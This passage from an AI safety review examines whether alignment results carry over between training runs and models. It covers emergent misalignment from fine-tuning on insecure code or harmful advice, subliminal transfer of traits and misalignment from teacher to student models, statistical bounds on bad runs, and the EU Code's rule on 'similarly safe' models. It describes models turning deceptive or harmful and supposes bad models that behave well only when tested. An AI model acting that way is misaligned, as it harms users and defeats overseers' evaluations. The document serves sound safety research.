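The 25 reward models did about equally well on new pairs similar to their training data. At the largest size, their accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when each model picked the best of 16 answers, two models with different pretraining seeds picked different answers more than half the time, on both summaries and dialogue and at every size.

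Picking the answer a reward model scores highest can reveal differences between reward models that don't show up in their average accuracy. Each reward model may overrate a few odd answers. These rarely affect its accuracy on ordinary pairs, but picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers tends to select them. Reward models with the same pretraining seed also overrated the selected answer to some extent, while those with different pretraining seeds scored it much lower. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. As training moved the assistant away from its starting point, the reward models agreed less about its answers, especially if their pretraining seeds differed.

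Combining the scores of five reward models made training more reliable, especially when the five came from different pretraining runs. But all five shared some errors. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats, and those trained to write good summaries wrote too much. These errors came from the training recipe, so a new seed would not have fixed them. How the reward models ranked particular unusual answers did vary from run to run.

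These reward models scored helpfulness and the quality of summaries, which are only a small part of what people mean by values. No large-scale study seems to have repeated pretraining with new seeds and then measured the values of the finished assistants. The largest models in *PolyPythias* have only 410 million weights, and Fehlauer and colleagues compared predicted text. D'Amour and colleagues came closer when they found that gender associations varied widely between BERT models, but BERT is not an assistant.

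Pretraining a model with many different seeds takes a lot of compute, which is one reason for the gap in evidence. Each pretraining run in the study by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on an H100 processor, so ten seeds for each of their four conditions would have taken about 800,000 hours. Hubinger's argument about deceptive alignment implies that final goals vary by seed when path dependence is high, but nobody can check this without such experiments.

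### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, recommending crimes or praising dictators, for example. They called this effect emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

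In the usual test, a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above about 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. The choice of questions has a large effect on the measured rate of misalignment. Betley and colleagues reported misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions, but 6 percent of the time on 48 questions they had registered in advance.

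Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on twelve open models with two fine-tuning seeds each. They trained one copy on insecure code and another on secure code, had both complete 240 sentences, and graded the completions from 0 to 10. Five models became significantly more misaligned with at least one seed. The table gives how many points lower the insecure copy scored, with an asterisk for statistically significant results:

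| Model | Weights | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Schreiber and Goldstein call the effect consistent in the top two models and inconsistent in the other three. But a significant result with one seed and not with another doesn't prove that the runs differ. If two runs had differences of 1.00 and 0.90, each with a standard error of 0.48, only the first would be significant, although the results are almost the same. The second seed gave the larger effect in all five models, perhaps because of the order of the examples. The same seed would give the larger effect in all five by chance about one time in 16, so this is only weak evidence that the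 seed matters.

Two seeds are also too few to estimate how often a recipe produces the effect. If only 22 percent of seeds produced it, two runs would still both show it about 5 percent of the time. If one run shows the effect and the other doesn't, that result is compatible with any share from about 1 to 99 percent.

When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all twelve became misaligned on the misalignment test. This is less surprising, because the test included questions about safety and harm. On insecure code, the models had learned an average of 93 percent of the coding task at the last checkpoint saved before misalignment became significant, so stopping early often avoided it. On medical advice, misalignment appeared after the models had learned an average of 39 percent of the task, so stopping early could not prevent it without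 losing much of what they had learned.

A published confidence interval may not cover variation between seeds. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports a rate of 27.7 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 21.3 to 34.6, for a 14-billion-weight Qwen model fine-tuned on bad advice with three seeds. The interval accounts for the choice of prompts. Rates by seed of 27, 28 and 28 percent would have the same average as 10, 30 and 43 percent, but would support very different conclusions about a fourth run.

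### The search for a better-aligned solution

If several solutions fit the fine-tuning data equally well, some might avoid broad misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for such a solution by changing the learning-rate schedule, which controls how large each training step is. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice. In some runs they lowered the learning rate smoothly, and in others they raised and lowered it repeatedly, which might push the model from one solution to another.

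The researchers then searched for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other, and recorded the largest difference in alignment among those pairs. With few test answers, this difference can look large because the search selects runs that scored well by chance. It shrank steadily as the researchers added test questions and answers, and they found no run that was clearly better aligned than another at an equal or lower loss. In most of their experiments with different models and datasets, misalignment rose as the training loss fell.

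This suggests that for this model and dataset, broad misalignment doesn't depend on which of several paths training takes. That is compatible with Schreiber and Goldstein's results, because a model that stops early has usually not reached the same loss. But all the runs started from the same trained model, and Kwok and colleagues found that fine-tuning from pretrained weights is far more stable than training from random ones. Zhang and colleagues point to earlier work which found that a narrowly misaligned solution exists but is harder for training to reach, so their failed search shows only what ordinary training tends to find.

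### Shared internal directions

Fine-tuning models on different kinds of harmful data also changes their internal states in similar ways. Nadaf examined three versions of the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, one trained on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports advice. On a scale where 1 means their internal states shifted in the same direction, the three versions scored 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes.

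Nadaf then tested whether such a direction causes the misalignment. Nadaf had the original model read identical answers, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a careful one, and used the differences between its internal states to define a small set of directions. Removing these directions from the model's internal states throughout fine-tuning reduced the misalignment rate from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5 percent. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time.

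Removing the directions during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in the training data, so Nadaf did not separate broad misalignment from the narrow behaviour. Removing them after fine-tuning instead eliminated about a third of the misalignment.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components in three similar versions of a smaller Qwen model. They ranked 368 attention heads by how strongly each moved the model towards misalignment. Three heads ranked in the top five in all three versions. Replacing each version's top five with the original model's heads reduced misaligned answers from 39 to 23 percent for medical advice, from 51 to 12.5 percent for finance, and from 42 to 11 percent for sports. The test used only nine prompts, but replacing random heads from the same layers had much less effect.

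In both studies, the versions started from one model and differed in their training data, so they already shared internal coordinates. The findings therefore don't show that a model from another pretraining run would use the same direction or heads.

### Data format and evaluation

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, July 2026) challenged how robust these results are. The researchers trained a Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. When the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, and it stayed aligned even after more risky training. After the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. They also found that sudden changes in the direction of weight updates, which earlier work had linked to misalignment, did not consistently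 coincide with changes in behaviour.

Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment, so their criticism weakens claims about recovery and its internal signs more than claims about the basic effect. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that aligned examples from almost any subject and type of task brought misalignment close to zero. Whether realignment is easy therefore remains disputed.

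In Nadaf's experiments, 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the 14-billion-weight model's answers were misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent when the same code was presented as educational. The contrast that Betley and colleagues used to define the effect was therefore absent or reversed, although it did appear in a more sensitive measurement of the first training step.

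The judging rule also affects absolute rates. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports results for alignment thresholds from 50 to 90. The rates changed with the threshold, but the pattern before and after fine-tuning stayed the same for all four models and all three tasks.

Two models with equal rates can also be misaligned in different ways. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, flattery and discrimination. To compare behaviours that were already common with rare ones, they divided each increase by the room left for it:

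shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If deception rises from 60 to 77 percent, for example, the shift is the rise of 0.17 divided by the largest possible rise, 0.40, which gives 0.425. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average rate of zero on those questions across the eight models, but still increased discrimination. Domingues and colleagues used one seed for each combination, so some of these differences may be specific to the run.

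### Which parts recur

The evidence supports different strengths of claim for different parts of the phenomenon:

| Finding | What varied | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice causes broad misalignment | Model, dataset and a few seeds | Probably a recipe-level regularity for many models |
| Insecure code causes broad misalignment | Model and two seeds | Depends strongly on the model, and possibly on the run |
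| A particular misalignment rate | Questions, judge and a few seeds | Specific to the model and the test |
| Fine-tuned versions share an internal direction | Dataset, with one starting model | A regularity among versions of that model |

Model size doesn't determine which training recipes cause misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment from insecure code only above 200 billion weights, but Haseeb and Tahir's 3-billion-weight models gave misaligned answers 27 to 35 percent of the time after training on harmful advice. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and misalignment. One of their models, Qwen3.8-27B, barely changed after training on any dataset, possibly because its unusual architecture prevented their fine-tuning method from modifying much of the network.

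### Subliminal learning

A model can also acquire values from another model through data that seems unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. In one experiment, they gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to owls, then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more often. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* reports that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model.

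A model with two weights, u and v, shows why a shared starting point helps a student acquire its teacher's traits. Suppose both weights start at zero, u is the model's liking for owls, and the model's output on number tasks is u + v. Training the teacher to like owls raises u to 1, which raises its number output to 1. A student with the same starting weights is then trained to match that output. Gradient descent raises u and v equally, so both end at 0.5, and the student acquires half the teacher's liking for owls without training on any text about them. In a different model, the number output might be v − u. Matching the teacher would then lower u to −0.5, and the student would like owls less.

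The same reasoning applies to large networks, for a small first step. Let εΔ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait, and J the table of how much each output on the number task responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about εJΔ. A step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηεJᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The overlap of this step with the teacher's change is

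Δ · (ηεJᵀJΔ) = ηε|JΔ|² ≥ 0

So the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the task. If the student started from different weights, its own table would replace the first J, and the overlap could be negative.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank and colleagues found that one internal direction accounts for most of the trait's transmission from teacher to student. When they removed this direction from the teacher during data generation, the student acquired almost none of the trait. When they added it to a model without the trait, the data that model generated passed the trait on. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must share a starting point, because they need the same internal structures to link a trait to the same slight changes in the numbers.

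Later experiments contradict the claim that it is required. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small models whose starting weights and training data they could vary separately. They counted the students that named the target animal with a higher probability than any student in a control group:

| What teacher and student share | Pythia students above all controls | Median increase among them (points) |
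|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Even in the last row, chance would rarely have put more than about 2 percent of students above all the controls. The effect therefore does not require a shared starting point, but in these models it is far weaker without one. In OLMo models with about a billion weights, the median fell less, from 9.6 points for the same model to 2.5 when both starting weights and training text differed. The strongest transfer between Pythia models often required long fine-tuning that also made the student worse at predicting text.

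These experiments vary the pretraining seed and measure a preference, but the researchers implanted that preference. The results therefore show how easily a preference passes between runs, but not which preferences a run develops on its own. The researchers also found that some *PolyPythias* models released as having different starting weights actually had the same ones, so they had to train replacements.

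Transfer is stronger when the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its sampled text. In this version, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token. Tang and colleagues found that preferences then passed between different models about as well as between copies of the same model. Filtering the text can't prevent this, because the teacher's probabilities still cover animal names. In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, excluding animal names from the loss sharply reduced the effect.

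Misalignment can spread in the same way. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher on harmful data, then used it to train a student on harmless prompts. Both started from the same original model. The student became misaligned even when it wrote all the training text and the teacher only scored the tokens. Changing the prompts changed how misaligned the student became, but the teacher largely determined which kinds of request the misalignment affected most.

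Developers who train new models on an older model's outputs may unintentionally pass on its values. If several new models (the students) learn from the same older model (the teacher), they may share a trait because the teacher had it. Repeating only the students' training would then make the trait look more stable than it is. To find out whether the full process reliably produces the trait, developers would have to retrain the teacher as well.

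## Applying alignment evidence from one model to another

Suppose a developer gives a coding assistant, model A, 1,000 tasks that it can't complete, and each time the assistant admits that its program doesn't work. The developer would like to conclude that another assistant, model B, will be just as honest. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Model A showed property P (here, admitting failure).
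2. Features F of model A produced P.
3. Model B also has F.
4. Nothing else about model B removes P.

The conclusion that model B has P follows only if premise 2 means that F produces P in general, and developers often have evidence only for a weaker claim. If they retrain model A without its examples of honest reports and it starts to hide its failures, the examples probably mattered. But they may have worked only in combination with something that arose by chance in model A, such as a habit its base model picked up in pretraining.

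The uncertainty also accumulates across the premises. If each premise has a 90 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 66 percent (0.9^4). Model B may still be honest for some other reason, but the evidence from model A doesn't show that.

### Four kinds of new model

How strong a claim premise 2 has to make depends on how much the two models share:

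| Model B | What it shares with model A | Claim that would support the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A new post-training of the same base model | The base model's weights and the post-training recipe | A regularity across post-training runs from this base model |
| A new run of the same recipe | Everything except the random seed | A recipe-level regularity with a stated share of runs |
| A larger successor | Much of the design, data and post-training | An architectural guarantee, or a regularity across recipes of increasing size |
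| Another developer's model | Usually the transformer design and next-token prediction | An architectural guarantee, or an optimum property that survives real training |

Alignment evidence is easiest to apply to another model when only the post-training is new, because the chance effects of pretraining are the same in both models. The refusal study of 150 models supports this, but only for post-training runs that differed in the order of their examples. If the developer adds a new stage or changes the reward, the argument also requires that property P still holds after the change.

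For a new run of the same recipe, the developer needs to know how often the recipe produces P. If 95 percent of runs produce an honest assistant, model B has a 95 percent chance of being honest. Tests of model A alone, however thorough, don't provide this figure.

A pattern found across training runs of one recipe doesn't necessarily hold for a larger successor, because the successor has a different recipe. To predict how the successor will behave, the developer could train models with several random seeds at each of several sizes and extrapolate the trend. A larger model with more training will probably keep model A's capabilities and may add others, but it could be either more honest or less honest than model A.

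The features a model shares with another developer's model support few conclusions about behaviour. Both models have a causal mask and a limit on how much they can reason without writing it down, and both base models may be well calibrated on familiar text. None of this implies that either model will be honest about failed programs. The two models might share that honesty because they learned from the same older model, but an outsider would have to know about that connection to infer it.

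### Why more prompts can't replace more runs

Model A's 1,000 honest answers limit how often it can be dishonest on tasks of this kind. Let b be the true share of dishonest answers. If the answers are independent, *n* of them will all be honest with a probability of (1 − b)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of b at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

(1 − b)^n = 0.05, so b = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

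For 1,000 answers, the bound is 0.3 percent. The same formula applies to training runs if *b* stands for the share of runs that produce a dishonest model and *n* for the number of runs. The developer has only one run, so the bound is 95 percent. Testing model A on a million tasks would lower the bound on its dishonest answers to 0.0003 percent but leave the bound on the share of such runs at 95 percent.

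| Independent runs, all clean | Upper bound on the share of bad runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

From about ten runs on, the bound is close to 3/n, so halving it takes about twice as many runs.

Averages have the same problem. Suppose a developer trains *n* models and collects *m* answers from each, every one to a different prompt. If models differ from the recipe's average by σ_run and single answers vary by σ_answer, the estimate of that average has a standard error of

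√(σ_run² / n + σ_answer² / (n × m))

Sampling more answers per model reduces only the second term. Suppose σ_run is 3.44 percentage points, as in the refusal study. With a failure rate near 50 percent, σ_answer is 50 points. The standard error is then 6.1 points for one model with 100 answers and 3.5 points for one model with 10,000. Splitting those 10,000 answers evenly across ten models lowers it to 1.2 points.

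A confidence interval calculated from one model leaves out the variation between training runs of the same recipe. Madaan and colleagues calculated such intervals for their ten models with 7 billion weights. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 6,511 difficult questions, the average interval was ±1.07 points, which corresponds to a standard error of 0.55. The standard deviation across seeds was larger, at 0.87. On HellaSwag, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.21, smaller than the standard error of 0.47. A developer with one run can calculate the standard error but not the standard deviation across seeds, so it can't tell which is larger.

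### What the clean-run bound assumes

The runs must be independent samples from the same training recipe, and runs that share a base model are not independent. If 20 percent of base models led to dishonest assistants regardless of post-training, and the rest led to honest ones, ten complete runs would all produce honest assistants only 11 percent of the time (0.8^10). Ten post-training runs from a single base model would do so 80 percent of the time, because they all depend on the same base model.

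In the refusal study, Chang and colleagues attributed 32 percent of the variance in failure rates to the base model and 19 percent to the post-training seed. Both percentages are uncertain, but they imply that ten post-training runs from one base model are roughly as informative about the recipe's average as 1.5 complete runs (0.51 / (0.32 + 0.19/10) ≈ 1.5).

Shared data causes a similar problem for claims about more than one dataset. All runs of a recipe use the same data, so the bound applies only to that data. A developer who collects new web text for the next model may include many documents in which programmers conceal their mistakes. Ten runs on the old text count as only one sample for a claim about training on newly collected text.

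The bound also assumes that testing always exposes a bad run. If the tests catch only half of the bad runs, the bound for ten clean runs doubles from 26 to 52 percent. If bad models recognize every test and behave well during it, clean results give no bound.

The bound is the highest share of bad runs reasonably consistent with the results, so a best guess would be lower. If every possible share seemed equally likely beforehand, the expected share after *n* clean runs would be 1/(n + 2), which is 33 percent after one run and 8 percent after ten. A developer with good reasons to expect honesty could justify an even lower figure, but those reasons would have to come from outside the tests of model A.

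### The cost of repeated runs

Madaan and colleagues used 256 A100 processors for each of their models, and training took 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds. One run therefore needed

256 × 50,000 × 4.3 / 3,600 ≈ 15,300 processor-hours

or about two and a half days. The ten runs took about 153,000 hours, and 59 would take about 900,000. Testing was far cheaper. A full set of 13 benchmarks occupied eight processors for an average of 3.5 hours, so one more training run cost as much as about 550 rounds of testing. This makes extra prompts a tempting substitute for extra runs.

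These models are small by current standards. The computation needed for training grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens, so a model with ten times the weights and ten times the text would take about 1.5 million hours per run. Developers can choose among several cheaper substitutes:

| Ten models obtained by | Total pretraining cost, in full runs | What they leave untested |
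|---|---|---|
| Training small models with a tenth of the weights and text | 0.1 | Whether large models vary in the same way |
| Branching from a checkpoint 90 percent of the way through | 1.9 | Everything settled before the branch |
| Repeating post-training on one base model | 1 | Everything settled in pretraining |

Training small models is the only option here that varies the whole process. At these sizes, even 59 of them would cost less than one full run. If a property varies among them, that is enough to refute a claim that this kind of training always produces it. If they all give the same result, it is harder to extend that result to larger models, because some capabilities appear in only a fraction of runs at certain sizes, and a disposition that depends on such a capability can't vary until the capability exists.

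Branches share the early part of training, where most of the differences between runs may arise, as Kwok and colleagues' results with image classifiers suggest. Ten branches that split off 0.5 percent of the way through training would cost almost as much as ten full runs, while branches that split off late enough to save much money may miss most of the variation. Researchers can still use late branches to test narrower questions, such as whether the last training data affects a model's later refusals.

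Repeated post-training is useful when the developer plans to keep the base model, as with regular updates to an assistant. Post-training each of three base models three times would also show roughly how the variation divides between pretraining and post-training. But for flaws that come from pretraining, the nine resulting assistants count as only three runs, so the bound is 63 percent.

### Testing only the deployed model

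A developer does not need to apply evidence from other models to a model it is about to release, because it can test that model. A direct test of model B requires no premises about model A, and it is better evidence than any inference from another model.

Much safety work concerns models that nobody can test yet. Researchers who find that a training method reduces deception have usually tried it on a few models, so other developers who adopt it are relying on the result to transfer to their own. Similarly, if a small experimental model learns to hide its shortcuts, the finding matters mainly as an early warning that a larger model might do the same. Developers also have to decide how to protect a successor before they train it. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires them to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their models have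 reached so far. They must also describe how future versions may differ in capabilities and propensities, the Code's term for dispositions.

Even testing before release can require applying results from one version of a model to another. OpenAI's policy, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), calls for testing dangerous capabilities on a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons, which may have to be a separate model. Applying the result to the released version is reasonable for capabilities, since a user who gets past the refusals may be able to use whatever the model can do. However, the test doesn't measure how often the released version refuses.

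### The EU rule on similar models

The EU's Code (available from the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*) contains a formal rule for making inferences from one model to another. The rule is in the chapter on safety and security, which applies only to the most advanced models. Independent experts wrote the Code, and signing it is voluntary. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

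The comparison starts from a "safe reference model". Under Appendix 2.1, a model can serve as the reference for a particular risk, such as cyberattacks, if it meets three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or the developer has completed the Code's full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office.
- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, propensities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models.
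- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

Appendix 2.2 then sets three conditions for treating a new model as "similarly safe or safer":

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
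- There are no known differences in design, capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and no other reasonable grounds to think it is greater.

The developer must also leave a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. A model that meets these conditions relieves its developer of several duties:

| Duty | Effect of the "similarly safe or safer" status |
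|---|---|
| Independent outside evaluation (Appendix 3.5) | Waived for that risk |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release (Measure 3.5) | Waived for that risk |
| A new report every six months for the most capable models (Measure 7.6) | Waived if the status covers every identified risk |
| Publishing a summary of the report (Measure 10.2) | Waived |

The rule removes outside checks, but the developer must still assess the risks, run its own evaluations, and justify the status in its report. If the reference model loses its own status, the developer has six months to find another reference model or carry out the duties it skipped.

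The benchmarks and the search for differences address the premises that the new model resembles the old one and that nothing has made it worse. Neither appendix directly addresses why the reference model was safe. A reference model that went through the full assessment has a written justification, but one released before July 2025 may have none under the Code.

How much the benchmark scores show depends on why the reference model was safe. If the new model scores lower on tests of skill, that is good evidence of its safety if the reference model was safe because it lacked the skill, but almost no evidence if the reference model was safe because it refused. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a study of whether benchmarks can demonstrate compliance with the EU rules, also separates capabilities from propensities.

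A developer could include benchmarks of dispositions, but "lower than or equal to" suits only some of them. It suits the rate of deception, but not the rate of refusing harmful requests, which should be high. A tendency such as caution can be too strong or too weak, so neither a lower nor a higher score is necessarily safe. Two models can also have equal average scores but different failures, as separate runs often did in the refusal study.

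The Code's condition about known differences mentions propensities. But a model from a new run of the same recipe has the same design, data and safeguards, and its developer may know of no differences even if the new model is vulnerable to different attacks than the original. A developer learns of such differences only by testing for them. The rule is therefore only as reliable as the internal evaluations of propensities that the Code requires.

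The appendices also don't expressly prohibit a chain of comparisons. A model that qualifies as similarly safe could complete the rest of the assessment and serve as the reference for the next model. Each comparison allows minor increases in capability, and these could add up over several models with no outside evaluation. Comparing every new model with the last one that outsiders evaluated would prevent this.

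### When developers test again

Companies' own safety policies also determine when an old result stops being sufficient. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compared twelve such policies in December 2025 and found that nine specified when or how often to test. Their rules included the following:

| Developer | When the policy called for new tests |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | For every frontier model it plans to release, and for updates that could plausibly reach a risk threshold its existing safeguards report doesn't address |
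| Google DeepMind | Before the first release of a new frontier model, and for later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |
| Amazon | During training, before release, and before major updates that could meaningfully improve capabilities |
| Naver | Every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | After a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements |

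Anthropic has since substantially revised its policy, in February 2026, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), provides for Risk Reports and external review of them. The older rule had one advantage over the EU's appendices. It compared each model with the last comprehensively assessed model, so several small improvements in a row would eventually trigger a new assessment.

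Most of these rules apply when a model becomes more capable. They would usually cover a newly pretrained frontier model, but further post-training can change a model's dispositions without making it more capable in any dangerous area. For example, Lu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on arithmetic reduced refusals. Such an update might not meet Google DeepMind's or Amazon's conditions for new tests. The EU's Code is broader because it lists a material change in propensities, including one caused by further post-training, as a reason to update the report. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must complete a new assessment before releasing the updated model.

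To apply such a rule, evaluators need a way to decide how much change is material. A report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre considers two approaches. Evaluators can measure the change in behaviour directly, by comparing capability profiles or answers to individual questions, or they can use proxies such as the amount of computation and data used in fine-tuning. Proxies take less work, but they can miss cases where a small amount of training has a large effect on one disposition. The report notes that thresholds are difficult to set and recommends experiments to test how well the proxies predict changes in behaviour.

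### Presumptions of safety and of danger

Some companies' policies also let them draw conclusions from other companies' models. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, presumes that its model is below a danger threshold if it scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than an outside model that evaluators have found to be definitely below that threshold. The thresholds concern biological and cyber capabilities. Comparing benchmark scores is a reasonable way to assess these capabilities if the benchmarks measure the relevant skills well, but it would not be a reasonable way to assess honesty or refusal.

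METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, makes the opposite presumption. The developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had taken precautions because their models might help people make biological weapons. Under the template, a model with similar scores on biological benchmarks counts as equally dangerous unless later evidence indicates otherwise. Similar models can also serve as warnings under the EU's Code, where a serious incident involving one can require a developer to update its own report.

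A model can be presumed dangerous on weaker evidence than it would take to presume it safe, because a mistaken warning leads to unnecessary precautions, while a mistaken exemption can put a dangerous model on the market. One bad training run shows, with 95 percent confidence, that at least 5 percent of runs turn out badly, which may be reason enough to change the recipe. After one clean run, up to 95 percent of runs could still turn out badly at the same confidence level.
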